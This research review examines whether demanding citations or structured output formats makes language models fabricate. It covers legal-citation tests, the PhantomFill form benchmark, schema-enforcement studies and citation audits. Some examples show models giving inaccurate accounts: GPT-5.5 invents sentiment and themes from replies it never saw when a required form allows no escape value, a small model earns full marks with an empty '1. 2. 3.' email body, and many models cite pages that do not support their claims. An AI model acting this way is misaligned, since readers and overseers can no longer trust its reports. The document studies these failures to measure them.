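The same Thai test gives the most recent figures for citing from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections without inventing any. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. At the other extreme, 53.0% of the sections that Nemotron 3 Nano Omni cited do not exist. Requiring citations therefore need not lead a model to fabricate them, even without documents, if it knows the material well enough.

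This result may not carry over to research papers. Statutes are a much smaller body of text than the scholarly literature, and their sections are numbered in order, so a model that remembers the code but guesses the section will often give a number that exists. When Mobini and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for academic references from memory, 15% to 22% still matched no real work.

A model can also cite a real section of law that is the wrong one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the models' citations with the court's using F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect agreement. When answering from memory, all but one of the proprietary models scored between 0.26 and 0.60. A low F1 does not prove that a citation is unsupported, because some of the extra sections may be relevant law that the court had no need to mention. But these scores leave room for many more errors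 than the near-zero rate of invented sections suggests.

### Whether the answers themselves become less accurate

Few experiments address whether asking for references raises the total number of false statements, and not only the number of false references.

In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot produce 36 academic-style documents under different constraints. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while prompts without constraints more often led to unsupported conceptual claims.

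The demand for citations may thus have moved errors from the claims to the references rather than added more. But 36 documents average nine per system, split among several prompts, so one unusual document could change the result. The two kinds of error are also hard to add together, because they are not equally harmful and a reader can look up a reference far more easily than a claim.

A better-controlled comparison, on older models, comes from *According to* (Weller, Marone and colleagues, 2023), which asked ChatGPT the same questions with and without an instruction to rely on Wikipedia. The model had no search tool, so it could use only the Wikipedia text it remembered. The first two columns below give the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one, and the third gives a score for partial overlap.

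| Added to the question | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.8 | 32.9 | 35.7 |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 78.8 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 76.6 | 33.9 | 36.2 |
| Go to Wikipedia and find direct quotes | 72.7 | 31.7 | 35.5 |
| A claim to have found results, then "Here's a direct quote:" | 70.1 | 27.6 | 33.1 |
| Use information from Reddit | 75.8 | 31.6 | 35.0 |

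Naming a source made little difference, and the simplest wording helped slightly on all three sets of questions. Demanding a quotation lowered the scores, by nearly 8 points on TriviaQA in the worst case. Part of this drop could come from the scoring, since an answer inside a longer quotation may not exactly match the expected answer. Scores would also fall if the model had to reproduce text it remembered poorly.

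Results for other models and subjects were similar or better. An older OpenAI model, Text-Davinci-003, gained 5% to 21% in relative terms on these three sets. With prompts that named the medical database PubMed or the US tax code, ChatGPT gained 0.7 to 3 points.

The instruction did change the wording of the answers. Weller and colleagues measured this with the QUIP-Score, the share of an answer's 25-character strings that appear verbatim in a chosen body of text:

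```
QUIP = (25-character strings found in the source text) / (all 25-character strings in the answer)
```

On Natural Questions, the instruction to use only attributable information raised the score from 32.8% to 37.0%. The researchers also checked 200 answers by hand and found hallucinations in 20% of the lowest-scoring answers and 6% of the highest-scoring ones.

This does not show that quoting prevents errors, because models both quote more and answer better when a question concerns something that appears often in their training data. A quotation can also be irrelevant. One small model wrongly completed Smokey Bear's slogan "Only you can" with "remember", then gave an explanation that overlapped more with Wikipedia's wording than its answer to the plain prompt had.

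Other researchers have trained models to quote. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) trained them to reproduce more of the text they had memorized and measured the result with the same QUIP-Score. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, which searches for documents, supports its answers with quotations and can decline to answer. People rated its responses as high quality for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for longer explanations. A test built around popular misconceptions showed a limit of the method, because a source can also support a false claim.

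*Evaluating ChatGPT Responses on Atrial Fibrillation for Patient Education* compared four ways of wording medical questions, one of which asked for statistics and references. The share of answers rated at least correct did not differ significantly between wordings (p = 0.350), though the wording that asked for statistics and references produced more answers that graders called perfect. Those answers were also much longer. Only 3 of the 64 answers contained any references, so the study tested the effect of asking for citations more than the effect of including them.

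### When citing competes with answering

Writing citations along with the text may also make a model's answers less accurate. In the comparison by Saxena and colleagues, human raters judged 69% of answers correct when the model cited as it wrote and 78% when the system added citations afterwards. These are averages over several methods and datasets, and the methods differ in more than the timing of the citations, so the gap is only suggestive.

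*C²-Cite* (2026) offers a closer comparison, with one version of a model fine-tuned on answers with citations and another on the same answers without them. The version that learned to cite gave less correct answers. The researchers suspect that citation markers draw the model's attention away from the meaning of the text. A modified method that ties each marker to the content of its source kept correctness high, so citing may not inherently make answers less correct.

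Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, show a similar pattern. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), OpenAI's models produced the most citations and scored between 39% and 59% on a factual check, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77%. The paper describes this as a trade-off between quantity and accuracy, but it compares different companies' models, which differ in many other ways. To test the trade-off, someone would have to ask the same model for more citations and see whether its accuracy falls.

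*FaaF* (2024) tested the demand for citations on models that were checking facts rather than writing answers. The models judged whether a text supported a given fact, and in some versions they also had to cite the supporting passage. When the text contained the evidence, requiring a citation kept the models from rejecting some supported facts. When the text was an answer written without reliable sources, the requirement raised the error rate because the models accepted facts that the text did not support.

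## Experiments that change the output format

In *FaaF*, the effect of requiring citations depended on whether the text contained the evidence. Tests of output formats need to separate the same two cases, because a wrong value is usually a mistake when the input contains the answer and a fabrication when it does not. Most researchers have tested only one of these cases, so a single figure for "the effect of JSON" would be misleading.

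### When the input has no answer

PhantomFill, the benchmark in which GPT-5.5 invented a public reaction to a social media post without seeing any replies, is the most direct test of missing evidence. Usman built 40 of these posts, on subjects such as health claims, urban policy and parenting. The model answers in one of three formats:

- two to four sentences of prose
- a JSON form in which every field accepts an escape value, either "insufficient_evidence" or null
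- a JSON form with required fields and no escape values, which asks for a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation

Nine of the 13 models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the other four come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows the share of answers that contained an invention. Nearly every figure comes from 40 trials.

| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Required form, no escape values |
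|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B (each) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

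Usman calculates two metrics from these results. The Coerced Fabrication Rate is the share of required forms that contain an invented value, shown in the last column. The Escape Utilization Rate is 100% minus the figure for the form with escape values, which gives 100% for GPT-5.5, 91% for Opus and 10% for Sonnet. Because of this subtraction, a model that refused in prose to fill in the form would also count as using the escape values.

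GPT-5.5's result is too large to be chance, with 95% confidence intervals of 0–13% for its prose and 91–100% for its required forms. No other model's rate rose nearly as much. Eight of the nine open-weight models already invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the form could not raise their rates much. Three of the ten models that reached 100% under the required form had also reached 100% in prose. Claude Haiku's rate fell from 55% to 0% because it refused the required form in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not fill it in honestly.

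The required form also helps explain the 100% rate, because a model that follows it has to invent a sentiment. The Coerced Fabrication Rate therefore mostly measures whether a model will break a form that it cannot complete honestly. GPT-5.5 could have broken the form, since the schema was only in its prompt, but it never did. In prose, it reported that there were no replies to judge from, but in the form it described opinion as "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen.

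Escape values had uneven effects. Usman concludes that all nine open-weight models ignore them, but Gemma 4 26B invented a reaction in 60% of forms with escape values, compared with 88% of its prose answers. Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, hardly used the escape values. Two of the smaller models invented reactions more often on these forms than in prose. The rate rose from 65% to 92% for Gemma 4 e4B and from 82% to 100% for Mistral 7B. Something about the form encouraged these two models to invent reactions even when they could choose an escape value.

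### Enforced forms and ignored instructions

Usman also ran five of the open-weight models with constrained decoding, which makes a refusal in prose impossible. Without escape values, the models invented something in 98% to 100% of trials, but the format left them almost no alternative. A more informative version allowed the escape values "insufficient_evidence" for the sentiment and the level of controversy, and null for the themes and the quotation. In about 200 trials, no model used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation. Two models used one for the level of controversy, a total of 12 times.

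The models may not have noticed that the evidence was missing, since all five had invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of their prose answers. This is a simpler explanation than Usman's, which is that the models choose not to use the escape value wherever it would mean giving up an answer. Nine of the 12 escapes also came from one model, Qwen2.5 7B. Running the same test on a model that abstains in prose, such as GPT-5.5, would show much more about what enforcement does.

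Explicitly telling models not to infer sentiment did not reliably help either. In an earlier version of the prose task, this instruction cut inventions from 39% to 4%. With the required form, it made no difference to four of the six models that Usman tested, including GPT-5.5. Claude Opus mostly refused the form with or without the instruction. Phi-4 went from inventing a reaction every time to never doing so, by entering null in every field. Each model had only ten trials, and the required form made it impossible to obey both the instruction and the schema. The result therefore shows which of the two a model tends to follow when they conflict, and instructions might still work when the form has escape values.

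### The customer nobody recorded

The second set of inputs is 20 customer support tickets. Each lists details such as the priority level, the length of the call and the number of earlier contacts, with a note that there is no transcript. GPT-5.5 showed exactly the same pattern as before. It invented information in 0% of prose answers, 0% of forms with escape values and 100% of required forms.

Usman scored each field of the required forms separately, which shows where the inventions were:

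| Field | Type | Forms with an invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | closed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | list with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quotation | free text | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 could write "no quote available" in the text field, but the closed list had no such option. The 100% figure counts forms with at least one invention, and GPT-5.5 mostly filled in the other two fields honestly. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard", but it did not do this in any of these 20 forms.

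Even some of the sentiment values are reasonable guesses rather than pure invention. GPT-5.5 entered "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. In prose, the model could have said it was guessing. A closed list doesn't let it add "probably", so the finished form makes the guess look like a finding from the call.

The three Claude models invented nothing about the customers in any format. Haiku and Sonnet answered every required form with a refusal in prose. Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, which software could read, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. When Usman supplied the transcripts, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every required field correctly, so general caution does not explain these refusals. Sonnet invented a crowd's reaction in 98% of its prose answers but never invented a customer's words or mood. The fabrication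 rate on one kind of form may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another.

PhantomFill is good evidence that a form can stop a strong model from giving an honest answer that it would give in prose, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens. It has one author, its inputs come from templates, and only one of 13 models shows the full effect. Code scored the forms, but another language model judged the prose, so differences of a few points between the formats mean little. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, including the Claude Fable models in the Thai legal test.

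### Why a wrong value is not always a fabrication

When the input contains the answer, researchers usually count how many values a model gets right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 5,324 texts, each with a question and a schema. Most of the texts were Wikipedia passages, and the rest came from scanned documents and meeting transcripts. Every model produced valid JSON for more than 84% of the texts, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

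It would be easy to read this gap as a fabrication rate. But Singh and colleagues counted a value as right only if it exactly matched the expected one, so very different kinds of error look the same in the score. These are some of the values that they marked wrong:

| Expected value | Model's value | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "15 to 35 years" | "25 to 35" | The model changed a number. |
| "country music artist" | "American country music artist" | The model added a detail that is not in the text. |
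| "ISITEK Project" | "ISITEK" | The model left out a word. |
| "December 1st" | "First of December" | The model gave the right date in other words. |

Only the age range and the musician's nationality could be fabrications, but the model may have misread the age range and known the nationality from training. A correct list in the wrong order also scores as wrong.

Exact matching is an especially strict test for meeting transcripts, because people in meetings seldom phrase things the way a form does. The best model matched 23.7% of the values from the transcripts exactly, but it scored 46.4% when partial word matches earned credit. The other three-quarters of the values therefore can't all be counted as fabrications just because they failed to match exactly.

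The accuracy figures also reflect formatting failures, because Singh and colleagues scored every value in an invalid output as zero. GPT-5.4 got 79.8% of values right and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B got 66.7%. Dividing each figure by the model's share of valid outputs gives about 80% and 79%, so nearly all of the difference between these two models comes from invalid JSON.

The same calculation helps interpret their small test of schema enforcement, which used 115 meeting transcripts and three models. The last two columns show accuracy divided by the share of valid outputs.

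| Model | Accuracy, schema in prompt | Accuracy, schema enforced | Accuracy in valid outputs, schema in prompt | Accuracy in valid outputs, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 27.0% | 27.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19.0% | 21.2% | 24.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 17.3% | 20.7% | 21.4% |

Enforcing the format changed how many forms were valid but had almost no effect on how accurate the valid ones were. Enforcement did not always produce more valid forms, and for GPT-5.4 the share fell from 86.9% to 80.8%.

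Singh and colleagues found that valid JSON often contains wrong values. They did not ask for the same information in prose, so their results do not show whether the JSON format caused the errors.

### Longer documents and larger forms

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) separates the errors more carefully. It defines an omission as leaving out a value that the document contains, and a hallucination as supplying a value that the document lacks. Hallucination in this sense comes closest to fabrication as defined here. A misread value counts as an accuracy error and broken JSON as a structural one. Each field also has its own matching rule, so "ABC Corp" can count as "ABC Corporation" while an identifier has to match exactly.

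Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tried to extract data from the same 35 PDFs, using forms with between 12 and 369 fields. Only 51% of the 210 attempts produced valid JSON, and 4.6% of all fields passed. The pass rate is low mostly because of company financial reports, whose 369-field form accounts for 84% of the fields in the test. No model ever produced valid JSON for that form. Without those reports, 28% of fields passed. Among fields in valid JSON, about 73% passed.

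The models returned nothing in 41 attempts and broke the JSON with a stray comma in 31, so most of these failures were not inventions. In the sports results, 90% of the forms were valid but only 12.5% of the fields passed, because one field could be a whole list of athletes that failed even when most of its details were right.

Ferguson and colleagues then repeated the test with the companies' own structured output features, which are supposed to guarantee valid JSON. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%. This is weaker evidence against enforcement than it appears, because nearly all of the drop comes from résumés. All three companies' software rejected the résumé schema as unsupported, so valid outputs on those 42 attempts fell from 26 to none. On the other four kinds of document, the total barely changed, from 81 to 77.

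That total combines large changes in both directions. On research papers, GPT-5.2's pass rate rose from 6% to 51%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 49% to zero. On credit agreements, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 87% to 70%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following the grammar may leave the model less capacity for reading the document, but they did not test this. One advantage of a failed form over a wrong value is that the software detects it.

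### The dispute over reasoning

The debate over whether formats make models less accurate predates these benchmarks. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared prose with JSON and other formats on older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, which generally reasoned worse in the stricter formats. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in prose, 75% when asked for JSON without a set schema and 49% when given one.

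Some of the damage came from the order of the fields. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to join the last letters of four names in OpenAI's JSON mode, it always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before doing any reasoning. The formats often helped in classification tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash became much better at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, possibly because JSON mode limited it to the available options.

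In November 2024, Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that specializes in structured generation. Kurt mainly objected that the prompts did not match. One JSON prompt told the model that it "must use the tool", but did not describe a tool, name the fields or mention JSON. Kurt reran three of the tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and scores were slightly higher with structure on all three. With the same JSON prompt for the last-letter task, enforcing the format raised accuracy from 73% to 77%.

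The criticism of the prompts is convincing. The new results are less so, because a four-point difference on a 150-question test is only six answers, and the company has a commercial interest in the outcome. Still, they show that the original drop was not inevitable.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, which the earlier dispute had mixed together. They tested six open-weight models on maths, science and logic puzzles in four formats, which gave 72 combinations. Accuracy changed significantly in 39 of them, and in 36 of those the change appeared with the request alone. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average from the request. However, enforcing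 XML lowered GPT-5.4-nano's maths accuracy by 59 points.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) argues that how much a structured format reduces accuracy depends on how close the task is to the limit of what the model can do. The experiment used a long JSON form with fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. Fan also asked for the same items in prose, to separate the effect of JSON from that of the extra demands. The table shows accuracy on competition maths problems.

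| Model | Free reasoning | Same items in prose | Same items in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's result seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found no loss for the same model. Length probably explains the difference. Fan attributes most of Haiku's drop to answers that ran out of tokens before they finished, which is more likely with a long form. But length does not explain every loss, because GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the token budget and no unfinished answers. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, so large losses may be the exception.

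Both studies found that models recover most of the lost accuracy if they reason freely first and then put the answer in the required format. The worst result came when Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer through a function call. The model wrote no reasoning first, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

A wrong answer to a maths problem is usually a reasoning error, so these losses are not fabrication rates. But the two can overlap when a format makes the model enter a number before working it out. The model then has to guess, and a reader can't tell from the finished form whether the number was guessed or calculated.

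### Enforcing a schema on small models

Small models are cheap and can run on a phone or laptop, but they often produce broken JSON, so developers have a strong reason to enforce a schema. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested how enforcement affects the answers. Three models with fewer than two billion parameters gave a total of 15,000 answers to arithmetic, logic and other short tasks under five sets of output rules. The most useful comparison is between asking for JSON in the prompt and enforcing a schema with room only for the answer.

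| Outcome | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100% |
| Correct answer, valid or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer in valid output | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in valid output | 49.5% | 88.9% |

This is some of the clearest evidence that structure can disguise errors. Enforcing the format hardly changed the share of answers that were both correct and usable by software. But without enforcement, more than a third of the outputs were visibly broken, so a developer could have rejected them or tried again. With enforcement, every output passed the format check and almost nine in ten were wrong. Ray recommends that developers track the rate of valid but wrong outputs separately, because a dashboard that shows only the share of valid outputs would show a great improvement.

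The effect varied by model. SmolLM2, the largest of the three, gave more correct answers with enforcement because it had done so badly without it. In a smaller study, adding a field for a short rationale raised accuracy from 26.8% to 36.5%, so part of the original loss may come from a format that left no room for reasoning.

Ray's most striking result, which is harder to accept, comes from 200 requests to schedule a meeting. Qwen2.5-1.5B produced valid JSON every time, whether or not the schema was enforced, but the share of correct calendar entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. In one case, the model turned a request for a 30-minute meeting into a 180-minute entry.

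If the model's output was already valid, enforcement should have had almost nothing to block, and the entries should have stayed nearly the same. Something else probably differed. For example, the software may have required a particular spacing or order of fields that the validity check did not. The errors also suggest a specific cause, since a general loss of ability would more likely have affected several fields. Of the 104 wrong entries, 102 were wrong only in the duration, the one field that takes a number. The other two also had the wrong topic, an error that occurred at least seven times without enforcement. The result doesn't reliably show what enforcement does in general, but it is a good reason to test a particular system before relying on it.

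*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) found that enforcement mostly helped. The study used a very small set of 14 tasks, such as extracting the details of a receipt, and five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Enforcement made every output valid, and the better of two enforcement programs raised the smallest Llama model's content score from 77.1% to 98.6%. Many of the original errors were ones a schema can fix directly, such as writing the price "4.98" as text instead of a number. Most of these tasks required less reasoning than Ray's, which probably explains much of the difference between the studies' results.

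One of Chavan's examples shows how a schema can improve a score without improving the work. The task was to search the web and email the results. With the schema enforced, the smallest Llama model produced both function calls with all the required parameters and received full marks, because the score depended only on whether the parameters were present. The body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan calls this a "hollow rescue". A more fluent model might have filled the same field with plausible findings, which would have been harder to notice.

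### What enforcement can and cannot do

In *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models. They kept the prompt and the expected format the same and changed only whether software enforced the format. Accuracy was the same or higher with enforcement in nearly all of their comparisons. Models still tended to do worse when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned freely. Like Lee and colleagues, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues attribute this to the prompt and format rather than to the blocking of tokens.

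They also prove that, for a given prompt and line of reasoning, enforcement cannot make the correct answer less likely if the schema allows that answer. Blocking invalid tokens leaves more probability for the valid ones. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, a wrong but valid answer 40% of the time and an unusable answer the other 20%. If blocking the unusable answers raises the other two equally, accuracy rises to 50%, but so does the share of responses that are wrong and pass the format check. The proof does not rule out this second effect, which is the one that matters for disguise.

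The proof also fits Ray's main results better than it first appears to. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in an invalid format as wrong. By that standard, enforcement lowered accuracy in Ray's tasks only from 12% to 11%, which could be chance. But the standard can also exaggerate the benefits of enforcement. Under it, correct JSON inside a Markdown code block counts as wrong, even though most software could easily remove the block. Gemma 2 9B scored zero on grade-school maths in JSON without enforcement and 87% with it, so the zero clearly does not measure its maths ability.

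Accuracy also rose when the schema included a fact about the answer. In the last-letter task, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% both without enforcement and with a schema that accepted any text. When the schema required exactly four letters, the model scored 71.0%. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". The four-letter rule led it to write "oyaa". The schema could correct this slip because the model had already worked out the right answer.

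Changing the allowed words can have the opposite effect. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews as positive or negative, but allowed only alternatives to those two words, such as "favorable" and "disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, although every review still had a suitable label. A closed list can therefore introduce errors even when it includes a correct option, if the model would normally use a different word.

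The proof depends on the schema allowing the correct answer. The required form in PhantomFill does not, so enforcing it makes a correct answer impossible, however capable the model is.

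## Audits of whether cited sources support the answer

Software can force a model to put a link after every sentence, but someone still has to read the linked page to check whether it supports the sentence. Researchers have checked thousands of finished answers this way. Their audits show how often citations fail, but most include no uncited answers for comparison.

### How an audit scores an answer

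An auditor splits the answer into separate statements, then downloads the cited pages. A person or another language model reads each statement alongside its source and judges whether the source supports it.

These audits check whether the cited page supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. A correct statement therefore fails if the cited page does not contain it, and a false one passes if the page makes the same mistake. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has a model judge the citation and the fact separately. Under the judge's instructions, a page that the software failed to download does not count as contradicting the statement.

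Most audits report some version of two scores. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by the sources cited for them. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the statement they are attached to. The table shows both scores for a hypothetical answer about a clinic, with four statements and five citations.

| Statement | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that help |
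|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic opened in 2011. | A gives the year. | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It treats 4,000 patients a year, a third of them children. | B gives the total and C gives the share. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Waiting times have halved since 2020. | D reports shorter waits but no figure. E covers only the clinic's funding. | No | 1 of 2 |
| Most patients live outside the city. | (no citation) | No | none to count |

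Recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and precision is 4 out of 5, or 80%. The uncited statement lowers recall but not precision, so a model that cites rarely but accurately can have high precision and low recall.

Small changes in the rules also change the scores. If D earned no credit because its statement is not fully supported, precision would fall to 60%. If the auditor counted the second statement as two, recall would rise to 60%. Scores from different audits are therefore hard to compare.

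In 2021, Rashkin and colleagues proposed the underlying standard, "Attributable to Identified Sources". A statement meets the standard if a reader would agree that it is true, given the source. In 2023, Gao and colleagues automated this kind of scoring in the ALCE benchmark, and Liu, Zhang and Liang audited search engines that write their own answers.

### From invented links to unsupported statements

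In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked seven models 800 medical questions. They used their software, SourceCheckup, to assess whether the source supported the statement in 58,000 pairs. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search had no support in its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Across the seven models, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported.

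An earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), covered five older models and 1,200 questions. GPT-4 wrote the questions from pages on the Mayo Clinic's website, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors), and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. SourceCheckup accepts a statement if any source in the answer supports it, so it does not penalize misplaced citations.

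| Model | Links that work | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

The models without search probably invented most of their broken links. Wu and colleagues looked for a sample of these links in the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, and found at most 6.5% of the sampled links from any one model.

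GPT-4 was tested with and without search, which allows a rough comparison, although the two versions had different prompts. Search almost eliminated broken links, which made up about three in ten links without it. The share of unsupported statements also fell from 58% to 31%, so search did more than replace fabricated citations with real pages that didn't support the answer. But the remaining failures were harder to notice, because a reader could no longer detect them by clicking on a link and finding it broken. With search, 46% of answers still contained a statement that none of the linked pages supported.

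Many of those failures came from missing citations rather than bad ones. With search, GPT-4 gave no sources in over 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for them, and every statement in those answers counts as unsupported. If these answers were of average length, they account for about 20 of the 31 percentage points, and only about 13% of statements in the answers that cited sources would lack support. Consistent with this estimate, only 4% of the working links from GPT-4 with search supported nothing in the answer, compared with 44% without search. Readers can easily see that an answer has no sources, so these failures are not disguised.

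Support also varied with the kind of question. With search, nearly 80% of GPT-4's answers to the Mayo Clinic questions were fully supported, compared with about 30% of its answers to the Reddit questions. A single page could often answer a Mayo Clinic question, while the Reddit questions were more open-ended and drew on many kinds of source.

### Newer models with and without search

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harder questions, and ran two of the models with and without search. The models answered an opening question and two follow-ups about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines or programming, with instructions to cite a source for each factual claim. The judging software opened the sources in full, including PDFs, and checked separately whether each reference was real and correct and whether the source supported the claim. The table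 shows the failure rates for questions about research papers.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 without search | GPT-5.2 with search | Claude Opus 4.5 without search | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or nonexistent reference | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Source does not support the claim | 73.8% | 51.6% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search cut reference failures by about 80% in both models. Support failures fell by 65% for Opus but only 30% for GPT-5.2. With search, GPT-5.2's references were nearly always right, but half of its claims still lacked support.

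The models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they may have cited many papers without reading past the abstract. Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers. Part of Opus's better score may therefore come from citing sources that were easier to read.

Search did not reduce errors on every topic. On legal questions, 33.5% of GPT-5.2's claims had either kind of failure without search, compared with 35.6% with it. On programming questions, where the test checked for nonexistent software packages and functions, the share of Opus's answers with an error rose from 25.7% without search to 29.0% with it.

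Fan and colleagues call every failed claim a hallucination, but a true claim also fails if the model cites the wrong page for it. They also extracted only claims that came with a reference, so a model could improve its score by leaving doubtful claims uncited, which would lower its citation recall.

On questions that required citations, failures became more common as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later, because its earlier answers become part of the prompt.

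### How many links are still invented

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from eight models with search and two research agents. They classed a link that failed to open as stale if the Internet Archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it did not. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's links failed to open, and between 3.0% and 13.3% counted as hallucinated.

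The two research agents had a higher combined rate of hallucinated links than the eight search models, 10.7% against 4.8%. But nearly three-quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, whose rate was 13.3%. OpenAI's agent's rate was 3.5%, lower than six of the eight search models. The agents' combined rate therefore reflects one Google product from 2025 more than research agents in general.

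The archive is incomplete, so this method can mistake a real page for an invented one. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) accidentally tested this in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* when they applied a slightly stricter version of the method to conversations donated by users of four chatbots. Of the links that ChatGPT took from its own search results, 2.0% counted as hallucinated, compared with only 1.0% of the links that did not come from those results. Most of the hallucinations counted among the search results are probably false alarms, because a page that a search engine returned almost certainly existed at some point. A measured rate of 2% or 3% may therefore consist mostly of false alarms, but a rate of 13% is too high to explain this way.

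Invented links are also fairly easy to remove. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks whether links work and let them correct their answers. The share of links that failed to open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, also used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

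The tool does not check whether a cited page supports the statement. If a model replaces a dead link with a working page on the same topic, the statement may still be unsupported, and the reader no longer has the dead link as a warning.

### Research agents cite relevant pages that lack the facts

For each citation in the research reports of 14 models, *Cited but Not Verified* checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows eight of the models.

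| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

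This is the strongest evidence from the audits that citations can disguise a lack of support. A reader in a hurry might check only that a link works and that the page is on topic. GPT-5.4's citations would pass each check more than 90% of the time, but the cited pages supported the facts less than half the time. Newer models did not always do better on support. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.6 well below Opus 4.5.

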